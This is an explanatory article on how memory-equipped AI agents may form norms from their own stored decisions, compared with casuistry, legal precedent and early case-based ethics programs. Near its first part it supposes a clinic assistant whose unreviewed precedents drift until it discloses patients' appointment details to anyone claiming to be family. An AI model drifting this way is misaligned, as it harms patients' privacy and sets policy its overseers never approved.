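# Learning norms from stored precedents in agents with long-term memory

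## What a stored precedent is, and how an agent's memory keeps one

An AI agent with long-term memory is a program, built on a language model, that keeps written records between tasks and consults them when it acts. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, but the collection of records changes from week to week. Many records hold facts or working methods. Others hold what the agent allowed or refused on an earlier occasion, and when the agent looks one of these up before deciding a similar case, the record works rather like an earlier court ruling. The agent can therefore come to permit what it used to refuse, or the reverse, without being retrained. The subject draws on moral philosophy, legal reasoning and recent engineering of agent memory.

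A hypothetical clinic uses an assistant to answer messages at its front desk. Patients' relatives often write to ask when an appointment is. The clinic's instructions tell the assistant to give appointment details to patients but do not mention relatives, so the assistant has to decide for itself, and it records each decision. In March, a woman asks for the time of her mother's appointment. Her number matches the contact on her mother's file, which also has a note from the mother asking the clinic to let her daughter arrange transport. The assistant gives her the time. In June, a man asks for the time of his wife's appointment. His wife's file does not list him as a contact and has no note about him.

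### How the agent writes and reads a record

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a new session normally starts with that window empty. An agent can therefore use in June what it learned in March only if it wrote it down. Anthropic's guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes the basic unit of such work as a run, in which an event arrives, the agent completes its task, and it saves information about what happened. The agent is inactive between runs.

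Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, puts the cycle into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\ x_t,\ a_t,\ o_t,\ r_t)$$

In the first, x is the input that has just arrived (such as the husband's message), M is the agent's memory, R selects the part of the memory relevant to x, g is the agent's goals, and a is the action. In the second, U produces the next state of the memory from the old one, the message, the action, the feedback o and any reward-like signal r. The model's weights, θ, have no time index t. Du allows for agents with partly fine-tuned models, but in the common case the weights are the same in June as in March, while the memory has changed. If the same message gets a different answer in the two months, with the same goals and leaving aside randomness in text generation, the difference is due to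 changes in M.

The equations also form a loop. The action in the first is an input to the second, so the assistant's decisions inform its later ones. Du concludes that one bad write can pollute the memory for many steps.

An Anthropic product follows the same cycle. Its developer documentation page, *Memory tool*, describes a folder of files that Claude can read and edit across conversations. The software automatically instructs the model to view this folder before doing anything else and to record its progress as it works. In the page's example, a user wants help with a customer-service ticket. The model lists the folder's contents, finds one file of customer-service guidelines and another of refund policies, and opens the guidelines before offering to draft a reply. The files are kept outside the model, in the Anthropic customer's own storage.

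An agent's *store* is the collection of records it keeps between sessions. An *episode* is a record of one event, including the situation, the action and what followed. A *lesson* is a general statement in words that the agent, or another model, derives from one or more episodes. *Consolidation* means rewriting episodes into lessons, or older lessons into newer ones. Engineers often use terms from psychology: episodic memory for events, semantic memory for general knowledge and procedural memory for skills. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, treats these terms as design vocabulary and warns against taking them as evidence that models remember as people do. In *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also divide memory by subject, into memory of the user and memory of the agent's own experience. The clinic's record of the March request is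 memory of the agent's own experience, although it contains many facts about a patient.

*Retrieval* is the choice of which stored records to place before the model when it decides. This choice matters mainly when the store is large, and the usual method then is to compare embeddings. A separate model turns each record into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get lists that point in similar directions. The system embeds the new request in the same way and computes its cosine similarity to each record. For two lists u and v, this is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they are mostly unrelated. The system then puts the records with the highest scores into the context window.

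Many systems score records on more than similarity. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) presents LLMA-Mem, a memory system for groups of agents. It scores a record by adding its similarity to the request and its importance, and an episode's importance is the score that the task earned. That is sensible for puzzles or programming, but at the clinic much would depend on how tasks were scored. If the score measured whether callers went away satisfied, a disclosure would outrank a refusal on the same facts, regardless of which was the better guidance.

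An agent may also store the right record and then decide without retrieving it. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent framework that had saved a rule for every recurring puzzle in a benchmark but selected only six entries before seeing each task. The right rule was available on 154 occasions, and the model received it on 40 of them. These were puzzles, not questions of permission, so the figure doesn't show how often a clinic's assistant would miss the relevant case.

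### One decision, stored in two ways

Here is how the assistant might store the March request as an episode:

> On 4 March, a woman asked when her mother's appointment was. Her number matched the contact on her mother's file, where the mother had noted that her daughter arranges transport. I gave her the time but did not name the doctor or the reason for the visit. The mother attended.

And here is a lesson that a model could plausibly derive from it:

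> If a family member asks for a patient's appointment time, give it.

The lesson is shorter and easier to apply, but it leaves out the mother's note, which was probably the best reason for answering. It also leaves out the check on the phone number and the assistant's care to give only the time. A reader can't tell from the lesson that it rests on a single case.

This difference matters in June. The lesson covers the husband because he is family and is asking for a time. If the assistant also has the episode, it can see that the wife has left no such note and that the clinic does not have the husband's number as a contact. These are *factors*, features of a case that count for or against a decision. They give the assistant grounds for *distinguishing* the March case, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a relevant way, though the assistant might not notice them.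 A later part covers the formal treatment of how far the March decision applies.

Even if an agent keeps both versions, the order in which it searches them matters. According to *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, an agent using LLMA-Mem first searches the procedures it has consolidated from experience, and searches episodes only if no procedure is relevant enough. An assistant that worked this way would find the lesson in June and never read about the mother's note. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives some reason to prefer the raw record, at least on abstract puzzles. On those puzzles, agents that were free to choose kept their episodes by default and did better than agents forced to consolidate.

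### Norms, precedents and their neighbours

A *norm* is a standard for what an agent may, must or must not do in a kind of situation. It doesn't have to be written down. If the assistant regularly gives appointment times to relatives who are listed contacts and refuses everyone else, it is acting on a norm, even if nothing in its store states that norm. The clinic might not approve of the norm the assistant acts on.

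A *precedent* is a recorded earlier decision that an agent treats as a reason to decide a similar case the same way. The decision need not have been right or made by anyone with authority. A judge makes a court precedent, but the assistant at the clinic's front desk made the March decision itself, and no one at the clinic has looked at it since. That decision is a precedent only if the assistant gives it weight in June.

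This last condition separates a precedent from a stored fact. The daughter's number on her mother's file is a fact, because it describes the world without recommending any answer. A bare log entry such as "4 March, gave the daughter the time" can be either. It is a fact to an auditor who reads it to find out what happened, and a precedent to an assistant that reads it and concludes that it may do the same again. Software often doesn't make this distinction. Docker's *Memory Tool*, the documentation for an agent from a company that makes tools for packaging software, lists facts, user preferences, project context and past decisions among the things an agent can keep in one database.

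A rule is stated in general terms, and its wording determines which cases it covers, whereas the reach of a precedent depends on comparing one case with another. Consolidation blurs this distinction by turning stored cases into general statements. Du imagines a customer-support agent that has processed hundreds of returns and condenses them into a policy under which customers who received damaged items within seven days qualify for express replacement. The policy reads like a rule, but no manager adopted it, and the only explanation for the limit being seven days rather than ten is the returns that the agent happened to see.

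A preference gets its force from the person who holds it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents whose behaviour depends on what they have retained, treats a fact as evidence to reason over and a preference as a standing instruction. A user can drop a preference at will, and it need not have anything to do with a past case. Approval is harder to classify. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes notes for itself, and one of its four kinds of note covers corrections that users give and approaches that they confirm. Suppose that the clinic's assistant did the same, and that a receptionist wrote "good, thanks" after the March reply. The receptionist might be expressing a preference about how messages are handled, or might be ruling on what relatives may know. Such a ruling would affect a patient who took no part in the exchange, and it is not obvious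 that a receptionist can make it.

A training example works by changing the weights, and its influence spreads through the whole model. Du observes that what a model learns this way is hard to audit, hard to delete and expensive to update, which is why most deployed agents keep their memories outside the model. A precedent stays in a file, where a person can read it and delete it. According to *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) draws a similar boundary, with a definition that excludes changes to weights and anything a model picks up within a single conversation. A clinic that fine-tunes its model on last year's episodes creates a borderline case, because each episode is then both in the file and in the weights, and deleting the file leaves the weights unchanged.

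### Agents that keep such records now

Memory of this kind is an ordinary product feature in 2026. Claude Code turns it on by default in local sessions. At the start of every conversation, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index to its notes, whichever comes first, and the model opens the longer notes when it needs them. Anthropic says that these notes, like the instructions people write for Claude Code, are context and "not enforced configuration". A stored decision can therefore influence the next one but not compel it, and a user who wants to block an action whatever the model decides needs a separate mechanism.

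Businesses can build on Claude Managed Agents, where several agents may share one memory store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* lists Netflix among the users and describes a log that shows developers which agent and session wrote a given memory. In May the company added a scheduled consolidation process called dreaming. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) explains that the process reviews past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns and revises the memories, either automatically or after a person approves the changes. It can review up to 100 past sessions, as The Decoder reports, and it builds a new store while leaving the original intact, so the original episodes can be kept alongside the lessons drawn from them. Harvey, which makes AI for legal work, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its tests with dreaming, but the lessons Anthropic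 lists from that work are workarounds for file types and quirks of particular tools, not judgements about what a lawyer's assistant may disclose.

The main question about a precedent is who or what permits it to influence an action. Ding and colleagues call this authority, and they found that research on persistent agents covers it less often than writing or retrieving records. Of the 435 works they coded, 269 dealt with retrieving records, 200 with writing them, and only 72 with authority.

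Suppose the clinic leaves its assistant running for a year. The store now holds several hundred decisions about relatives, nearly all of them the assistant's own, and the assistant answers each new request with a handful of the old ones in view. It may have worked out, case by case, a policy on relatives that the clinic never wrote but would gladly approve. Or one generous answer in March may have made the next a little more likely, until by winter the assistant was sharing information with anyone who claimed to be family. The two stores would look much alike to someone glancing through the folder. Does an agent that collects such records learn a norm or drift from one?

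## Casuistry: moral judgement from cases

Casuistry settles moral questions by comparing a new case with earlier ones whose answers seem clear. Moralists and judges drew norms from past decisions long before software stored them, and they have argued at length about whether this works. According to the bioethicist John Arras in "Getting Down to Cases", a chapter of *Methods in Bioethics* (2017), casuistry began in the early Middle Ages as a way to apply religious precepts to particular situations. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, its best practitioners wrote with some sensitivity about truth-telling, usury and the limits of revenge. By the late seventeenth century it had degenerated into hair-splitting for personal convenience, and the word is still an insult. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin tried to revive the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), and their version later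 inspired some of the programs that the next part describes.

"Casuistry" has a modest sense and an ambitious one. In the modest sense, it is the skill of applying general principles to particular situations, which anyone with principles needs. A person who believes that killing is wrong still has to decide whether switching off a ventilator is killing. In the ambitious sense, the principles themselves come from decisions about cases, much as the rules of English common law grew out of judges' rulings without an initial legal code. Only the ambitious sense implies that people could learn a norm from cases alone.

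### Paradigms, taxonomy and maxims

Arras explains the method through the case of Robert Johnson, a baby born at 28 weeks. Ten months later Robert was still in intensive care. He weighed 6.6 pounds, depended on a ventilator, had suffered strokes and seizures, and could not absorb nutrients. The doctors had begun to feel that they were torturing him for no good reason, but his parents hoped for a miracle and demanded that everything be done.

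A casuist would first describe all this in detail, including what each person wants and how they came to disagree. The description brings up *maxims*, short general statements that people ordinarily appeal to in such a situation. Two maxims here are that parents should normally make medical decisions for their children and that doctors need not offer futile treatment. Each maxim holds only presumptively, which means it gives the answer unless something about the case defeats it. When two maxims conflict, casuists recognise no ranking that settles the matter in advance. The answer depends on details such as how much pain the treatment causes and how likely it is to work.

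The casuist then places the case in a taxonomy, which orders similar cases by their distance from *paradigm cases*, whose verdicts are plain. Jonsen and Toulmin's examples are typical cases of cruelty, kindness, fairness or lying, whose merits even a small child "knows at a glance". In the taxonomy for Robert's case, the paradigm at one end is the ordinary case of well-meaning, well-informed parents choosing for their child. At the other end is an earlier case from the same hospital unit. The baby had a fatal chromosomal disorder and a bowel that had formed outside the body, and the parents wanted surgery because they believed it was God's will. The team refused because the operation would have been painful and futile.

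Robert's case lies between these two, and the casuist locates it by analogy, comparing it with each paradigm in the respects that matter. The team judged that treatment was futile and extremely burdensome for both babies, and that this outweighed the differences between their conditions. The earlier refusal, which had departed from the usual deference to parents, therefore became a precedent for judging later cases. Jonsen (1991), in *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, uses "kinetics" for this kind of movement, in which unusual circumstances turn a marginal or exceptional case into a paradigm.

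### From clear cases to norms

Jonsen and Toulmin's best-known evidence comes from the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, which Congress asked in the 1970s to develop ethical principles for experiments on people. Jonsen was a member and Toulmin a consultant. The commissioners came from different disciplines, religions and schools of philosophy. According to Arras, Jonsen and Toulmin reported that the commissioners put these differences aside and discussed cases, starting with clear examples of harm or unfairness and moving on to harder ones from medical research. They reached agreement this way and, according to *The Abuse of Casuistry*, disagreed only about their reasons for it. They wrote their statement of principles, the *Belmont Report*, only at the end.

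Set out in steps, the argument for learning norms from cases runs as follows:

1. People are more certain of their judgements about some cases than of any principle that would explain those judgements.
2. If a new case is like one of these in the relevant respects, the same judgement applies to it.
3. People can therefore learn norms by starting from the clear cases and working outwards, without a moral theory.

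Starting from cases has some merit. Most people are more certain that killing someone without their consent is wrong than they are of any theory of why. They would drop an attractive principle if it implied that such a killing was acceptable.

### Firm judgements and shared prejudices

The commission's experience is weaker evidence than it looks. Jonsen and Toulmin were describing a body they had worked for. Beauchamp, who wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* with James Childress and has his own approach to defend, notes that the commission struggled with principles from 1974. This fits poorly with the idea that principles came as an afterthought, although both accounts could be true if the commission settled cases while it spent years arguing about principles.

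A bigger problem is that people can agree on a case because they share a prejudice. Arras argues that if moral certainty rests on intuitions about cases, and those intuitions come from unjust practices, casuistry will only refine the injustice. A case he uses elsewhere in the book to make a different point shows how this could happen. In 1963 the physician Chester Southam and his colleagues injected live cancer cells into 22 elderly, debilitated residents of a nursing home to test a hypothesis in immunology. Southam had federal funding and the backing of the medical profession, and leading journalists ridiculed his critics. New York's Board of Regents nevertheless charged him with unprofessional conduct. A casuist who had consulted senior researchers at the time might well have placed the experiment close to the acceptable paradigm, and would hardly have considered the patients' wishes, which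 now seem the most important factor, when describing the case.

Casuists can reply that a culture usually contains values its members can use to criticize its practices. Martin Luther King, for example, spoke to white racists as a fellow Christian and appealed to convictions they already professed. Casuists can also reply that people who start from theory do no better. Philosophers endorsed equal respect for centuries while confining women to a private sphere where, in their view, it didn't apply. Arras accepts both replies but finds it harder to answer a related worry, that power shapes the conversation in which people interpret cases. Doctors and policymakers largely decide which problems count as bioethical cases, and the account of a case often comes from the senior doctor and leaves out the nurses' view.

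These replies defend casuistry against its rivals, but they don't defend the claim about certainty. Southam's supporters were presumably certain too. Firm agreement about a case is some reason to trust the judgement, and a stronger reason when those who agree include people the decision would harm.

### What makes two cases alike

Any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others. In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer therefore argues that the maxim "treat like cases alike" is nearly empty, because a judge can't apply it without a substantive test of which similarities count. Larry Alexander (1996) goes further in *Bad Beginnings*, arguing that legal reasoning by analogy, if it means seeing relevant similarities without any further principle, doesn't exist and would be flawed if it did.

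Emily Sherwin, another legal scholar, gives an example in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006). Two people claim the same space in a cave. One owns the land above it and the other owns the cave's entrance, which is somewhere else. Earlier courts have held that minerals belong to whoever owns the surface, so the judge reasons that the cave does too. Sherwin points out that this conclusion, if it is reasoned, rests on a rule that gives everything below ground to the surface owner, because the fact that minerals and caves are both underground can't justify it. The merit of that rule is that it is easy to apply and prevents disputes. A judge who cared more about putting the cave to use might prefer a rule favouring the person best able to develop it.

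In ethics, the choice of comparison can decide the question. Arras describes a debate over whether surgeons may take hearts for other babies from anencephalic infants, who are born without most of the brain and soon die. Supporters compared these infants to brain-dead patients, from whom surgeons already take organs. Opponents compared them to fetuses that cannot survive, and the National Commission had ruled out research that would shorten such fetuses' lives. To choose between these precedents, a casuist needs views about what death is and what respect for a dying infant requires, which the precedents don't supply.

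Casuists differ on how much of this objection to concede. On the view Arras calls "hard-core", principles only summarise verdicts that people have already reached, so they cannot be used to criticise those verdicts. "Soft-core" casuists give principles some force of their own and treat paradigm cases as the clearest instances of those principles. Jonsen moved towards the soft-core view in later work, accepting maxims from theology, law and ethical theory. This answers the objection but concedes that cases alone do not produce the norm.

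A more practical reply is that people can often accept the same comparison for different reasons. A New York task force on surrogate parenting concluded that surrogacy contracts amounted to selling babies, although its members might have given quite different explanations of what is wrong with that. This is an advantage in a society whose members will not agree on a theory, but it helps less when their unspoken reasons support different answers in the next case. After the courts let Karen Quinlan's family withdraw her ventilator, Claire Conroy's case raised the question of withdrawing a feeding tube from a woman with severe dementia. Later readers could draw different principles from the same facts about Quinlan. Her case was a good guide to Conroy's if what mattered was her bleak prognosis and the balance of burdens and benefits, but a poor one if what mattered was that she was permanently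 unconscious or on a ventilator.

Even a sound analogy can leave out something that matters. Arras imagines a casuist who argues that public insurance should cover heart transplants because it already pays for dialysis and open-heart surgery. Each comparison may be fair, but comparing one expensive treatment with another does not show how much it will cost to cover them all, or which other patients will go without care.

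### Features that change direction

Even if a casuist has correctly identified the relevant features of a case, those features may not count the same way in the next one. W. D. Ross, a Scottish moral philosopher of the early twentieth century, held, however, that some features always carry weight. For example, a promise creates what he called a prima facie duty to keep it, which a more important duty can outweigh. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Ross offered no principle without exceptions for what a person should do overall, but he relied on general principles about which features count.

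Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of *particularism*, rejects even those. His version depends on holism about reasons, the idea that a feature which favours an action in one case may be neutral in another or count against it. If a treatment will prolong a patient's life, that is usually a reason to give it, but for a baby who is in constant pain and cannot recover, it might be a reason to stop. In his entry for the encyclopedia, *Moral Particularism*, Dancy says that principles are at best "crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need.

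Particularism makes past verdicts less informative, even though it seems to support casuistry and the hard-core casuists are particularists of a sort. If prolonging life can count for treatment in March and against it in June, then finding that feature in both cases doesn't justify applying the March verdict in June. The casuist has to know what else in the March case made prolonging life count in favour of treatment, and a record of the case may not mention it.

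Dancy's critics mostly argue that his examples describe the relevant features too crudely. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that the examples do not involve ultimate reasons. On his view, prolonging life matters because of something further, such as the good that a longer life will hold for the patient, and that further reason need never change direction. Crisp also thinks it hard to deny that some considerations are invariant. For instance, he holds that if an action makes a non-rational being suffer, that always counts against it, even if something else justifies the action. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity defends a compromise on which some considerations vary in direction and others don't.

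The compromise seems enough for most casuistry. Maxims already have "normally" built into them, and casuists compare cases closely to find the circumstances that make the normal direction fail. Under the compromise, a precedent gives only a presumption about the next case, and the presumption is weaker when less is known about the circumstances of the first. A later part covers formal models of how far a precedent should bind despite differences between the cases.

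### The case that happens to come up

In law, a judge who decides one case usually makes a rule for many others. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, thought it a merit of the common law that judges decide the case first and find the principle afterwards. Defenders of this approach usually say that a real dispute lets a judge see how a rule will work in practice. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), argues that the dispute may mislead the judge more than it helps.

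A rule covers a whole class of future cases, so to write a good one, a judge has to estimate what those cases will be like. She sees only one of them in full, and it may not be typical. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how common something is when an example comes easily to mind, which they call the availability heuristic. After a recent hurricane, for example, people expect more hurricanes in the next ten years. People also stay too close to the first example they consider, even when warned, and in later examples they notice mainly the features that the first one made prominent. The judge also has to decide the case in front of her and wants to decide it fairly, so she may choose whichever rule most directly gives the right result for the two parties.

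Schauer's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). A public official in Alabama had won a libel judgment against the newspaper, and the Supreme Court saw a powerful man and a hostile jury punishing supporters of civil rights. It ruled that public officials can win such cases only by proving that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. No other country adopted that rule in the following forty years. Schauer argues that the same justices, if asked only to write a libel rule for public figures, would almost certainly have written a different one, though he does not say that the rule was wrong. In another case he discusses, the Court set a standard for expert evidence while dealing with a witness who blamed a manufacturing defect for the failure of a bald, badly repaired tyre. The Court had no serious data on how many experts are as unconvincing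 as that witness.

Schauer doubts that later cases will correct such mistakes, partly because of which disputes reach a court. A rule that gives the right answer 99 percent of the time may look bad to judges who mostly see the other 1 percent, and they may change it when they should leave it alone. When a bad rule is clear, the side it disadvantages will often settle, so the case that might have led judges to correct it never reaches court.

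It is uncertain how much of this distortion happens. Estimating the frequency of hurricanes is a different task from writing a rule, and Schauer presents his court cases only as proof that distortion can occur. He concedes that his choice of examples may be biased in the same way. Legislatures are prone to it too. For example, "Megan's Law", on notifying communities about sex offenders, followed the murder of one child.

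Sherwin accepts most of Schauer's diagnosis but thinks the common law contains a partial remedy. Before ruling, a judge has to search for earlier decisions and compare their facts. The judge will usually find at least one case in which the existing rule worked well, and Sherwin suggests that one or a few such examples may be enough to keep the current dispute from dominating the judge's thinking. The benefit comes from the search, so it doesn't depend on whether analogies prove anything. Sherwin says she has no data for this. If the earlier cases also reached court because the parties would not settle, reading more of them gives the judge a larger sample but not necessarily a more representative one.

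A different reply is that concrete cases sometimes help people think. Rachlinski, in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006), cites a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Fewer than 25 percent get it right when the rule is about letters and numbers, but about 75 percent do when it is about under-age drinking in a bar. Legislators who work without cases also fail to foresee what their laws will do, and Rachlinski gives the example of a statute against the mafia that prosecutors and private parties later used in many other kinds of dispute. He concludes that neither making law from cases nor legislating without them is better in general. The puzzle, though, shows that a familiar setting helps people spot violations of a rule they already have, which is easier than deciding what the rule should be.

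Schauer and Sherwin largely agree that a court should decide early cases narrowly and announce a general rule only after it has seen a good number of them. Schauer warns that delay is only a partial remedy, because the first case may shape how the court sees every later one.

### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls described a method for bringing principles into agreement with judgements about cases, a state he called *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts with the judgements she is most confident of and looks for principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she may revise either one, continuing until they agree. In a passage that Sherwin quotes, Rawls says that this is an equilibrium because principles and judgements finally coincide, and reflective because the person knows which principles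 her judgements conform to and where those principles came from.

The hospital unit's two cases suggest the principle that doctors may refuse a treatment which hurts a child and cannot help. Suppose the parents of another dying baby ask for one more day on the ventilator so that his sister can arrive and say goodbye. The extra day will not help him, yet many people would grant it. The team could revise the principle to allow a short delay when the child can be kept comfortable. Or it could decide that its sympathy for the family has misled it, and that a child should not undergo treatment for someone else's sake. A hard-core casuist would always change the principle, while someone who deduces every answer from a theory would always overrule the judgement about the case. Under reflective equilibrium, the team may do either, depending on which change fits better with its other convictions.

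This is close to what the soft-core casuists accept, and perhaps to what committees already do. The Institute of Medicine's *Public Moral Discourse* (1995) argues that ethics commissions do not reason in a fundamentally different way from moral philosophers, if the philosophers' method is properly understood. The National Commission's history fits that description at least as well as it fits the claim that principles only summarise cases.

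The method does not remove the worry about prejudice, because prejudices can be consistent with one another. Defenders of *wide* reflective equilibrium respond by also testing judgements and principles against background theories, for instance about what a person is or how societies work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics* expresses doubt about how much this adds, since those theories presumably grow out of intuitions about cases too. The doubt seems fair for moral theories but less so for plain facts, such as what a patient understood when she agreed to an injection. It also matters whose judgements are included. Southam's colleagues could have made their principles and verdicts agree completely without asking the nursing home's residents what they thought.

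## Early machine ethics programs that reasoned from cases

In the 1990s, a few years after Jonsen and Toulmin tried to revive casuistry, researchers in what is now called machine ethics began to write programs that compared moral cases. The survey *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes programs that start from rules, such as Kant's categorical imperative or the laws of war, from programs that start from examples. The programs described here mostly start from examples. Their developers had to decide what a record of a case should contain, which casuists could leave vague.

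### Truth-Teller

*Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes a program that takes two dilemmas about telling the truth and writes a short comparison of them. Ashley had earlier worked on HYPO, a program that argues from legal cases. Truth-Teller draws on a procedure by the medical ethicist Carson Strong but does only the comparison. In Strong's procedure, a person finds a paradigm case for each available option and then works out which paradigm the new case most resembles.

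In the main example, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell his client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers halfway through the season that the star player is three months over the age limit. He must decide whether to ignore it.

The program can't read these stories. A person first has to code each one as a network of people, relationships, possible actions and reasons for each action. About 80 kinds of relationship are available. Every reason belongs under fairness, veracity, producing benefit or avoiding harm, and has labels for how critical the consequences are, whether the reason is altruistic and whether an ethical principle supports it. The program then works in four phases:

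1. *Alignment* matches the reasons in the two cases. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the other teams have a right to a game played by the rules. These match only at the general level of fairness. Terry's wish to set children an example of honesty has no counterpart in Victor's case.
2. *Qualification* compares the strength of the matched reasons. Fairness weighs more for Victor, because a client places more trust in a lawyer than opposing players place in a coach.
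3. *Marshalling* selects which similarities and differences to present. Which ones it selects depends on whether the dilemmas are comparable at all.
4. *Interpretation* turns the selection into English.

The second phase uses an explicit test of strength. Let c be how critical a reason is, and let q range over its other labels, such as trust, duty and altruism. Reason X is stronger than reason Y when

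$$c_X > c_Y \quad\text{or}\quad \big(q_X > q_Y \text{ for some } q,\ \text{and } q_X < q_Y \text{ for no } q\big).$$

If two reasons are equally critical, but one involves more trust and the other is more altruistic, the program treats neither as stronger. It has no rule for weighing trust against altruism, much as casuists recognise no fixed ranking of maxims.

The program's output for Victor and Terry gives reasons why each man has the stronger case for honesty. Victor's is stronger because his client trusts him. Terry's is stronger because children are watching, he would probably gain little from silence, and his reasons for honesty are unselfish, whereas Victor may partly want the client's future business. The output includes no conclusion that either man should tell the truth. The program treats Victor's dilemma as hard to compare with Josh's, because a murderer has asked Josh for the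 address of the murderer's last surviving ex-wife, and a life depends on Josh's answer.

McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade twenty of the program's comparisons of randomly selected pairs of cases, along with two comparisons written by a law professor and a graduate student in medical ethics. The ethicists knew that people had written some of the texts, but not which ones. On scales from 1 to 10, the program averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context. The human texts averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8, though two of the program's comparisons scored higher than one of the human texts on all three scales. In a second test, the ethicists graded, as a set, five comparisons of Victor's case with other cases, and the program's averages rose to 6.7, 6.9 and 7.0.

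Two human texts are too few for a fair comparison, and they covered different pairs of cases than the program's texts did. One of the five graders was Strong. McLaren and Ashley concluded only that the program's comparisons were mostly reasonable but not as good as people's. Several graders complained that the program's texts never covered what would follow if the facts were slightly different.

The grades also depend on the coding being right. Whoever coded Victor's case had already judged that his inexperience gives the client a claim to be told, which is most of what a casuist would want to argue about. Schauer's complaint that likeness depends on a prior test of relevance applies here too, though this test is written down, so critics can inspect it.

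### SIROCCO

Truth-Teller had no official answers to learn from. For his next program, SIROCCO, McLaren used rulings from the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States. *Capturing the Dialectic Between Principles and Cases* compares this board to judges, because it explains its decisions in written opinions that apply a code of ethics and cite past cases. Its rulings are *adjudicated cases*, meaning cases for which people with the authority to do so have decided the right answer.

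In one case, tenants had sued the owner of their apartment building over defects. The owner's lawyer hired an engineer, who found structural faults that the lawsuit had not mentioned and that he believed put the tenants in immediate danger. The lawyer told him to keep this confidential because of the lawsuit, and he did. The board ruled that the engineer had acted unethically.

The engineers' code already required members to put public safety first and to keep clients' confidences, but it did not specify how much danger justifies breaking a confidence. The ruling partly clarifies this by linking the principle of public safety to particular facts, such as an immediate danger and a client's demand for silence. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, calls this *operationalization*. He thinks it is difficult, if not impossible, to define such principles intensionally,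 by stating conditions from which the answer can be deduced. A series of rulings can define them extensionally, through the instances to which experts have applied them. This resembles soft-core casuistry more than hard-core, since the board starts with a written code and the cases give it content.

To use SIROCCO, a person translates the facts of a new case into a restricted language of standard events, recording who was involved and what order things happened in. The same story can be translated in more than one way, so McLaren and Ashley built a web tool to make descriptions more consistent (*Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO*, 1999).

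The program then retrieves cases in two stages. The first quickly compares the kinds of fact in the new case with those in every stored case to produce a shortlist. At this stage, an engineer who hides a danger from a client could look much like a client who hides one from an engineer. The second, slower stage tries to match the people and events of the new case with those of each shortlisted case, so that the engineer corresponds to the engineer and events come in a similar order. From the best matches, the program follows the links that the board made and suggests principles and precedents for the user to consider. It does not recommend what the engineer should do, and *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) observes that both of McLaren's programs avoid moral judgements in this way.

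McLaren ran an ablation to test whether operationalization helped, comparing SIROCCO with a version that lacked the board's links between principles and facts. The full program better predicted which principles and past cases the board had cited. It also did better than a full-text retrieval program, which searches for matching words. McLaren and Ashley (2000) had already reported that SIROCCO was more accurate than competing methods that didn't use the links. The board's rulings evidently contain information about relevance that a search on the wording of the facts misses.

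Predicting a board's citations is a narrower skill than judging a case. If the board regularly overlooked a principle, a program that also overlooked it would score well.

In *Can temporal representation and reasoning make a difference in automated legal reasoning*, McLaren and Ashley (2011) also report negative results from testing whether their representation of time improved retrieval. They still expected it to be useful for legal narratives. The order of events nonetheless seems ethically important, since an engineer who warns a client before a collapse has behaved differently from one who speaks up afterwards.

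*Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained Extraction* describes a newer system, ProEthica, which works with the same board's cases but uses a language model to extract the facts. ProEthica divides each case into nine components, including roles, principles and actions, and compares them separately, so a user can see which component produced a match. In a test on 119 cases, its structured methods recovered the precedents that the board had cited at 3 to 8 times the rate of random selection. They also did better than embedding whole sections of text. Random selection is easy to beat when most cases are irrelevant, so the system could still miss many precedents.

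### MedEthEx and GenEth

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted a program that would derive a general principle from verdicts on cases. With Chris Armen, they built MedEthEx, which they described in 2006. It uses duties from Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* and, according to *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, calibrates its assessments with expert judgement.

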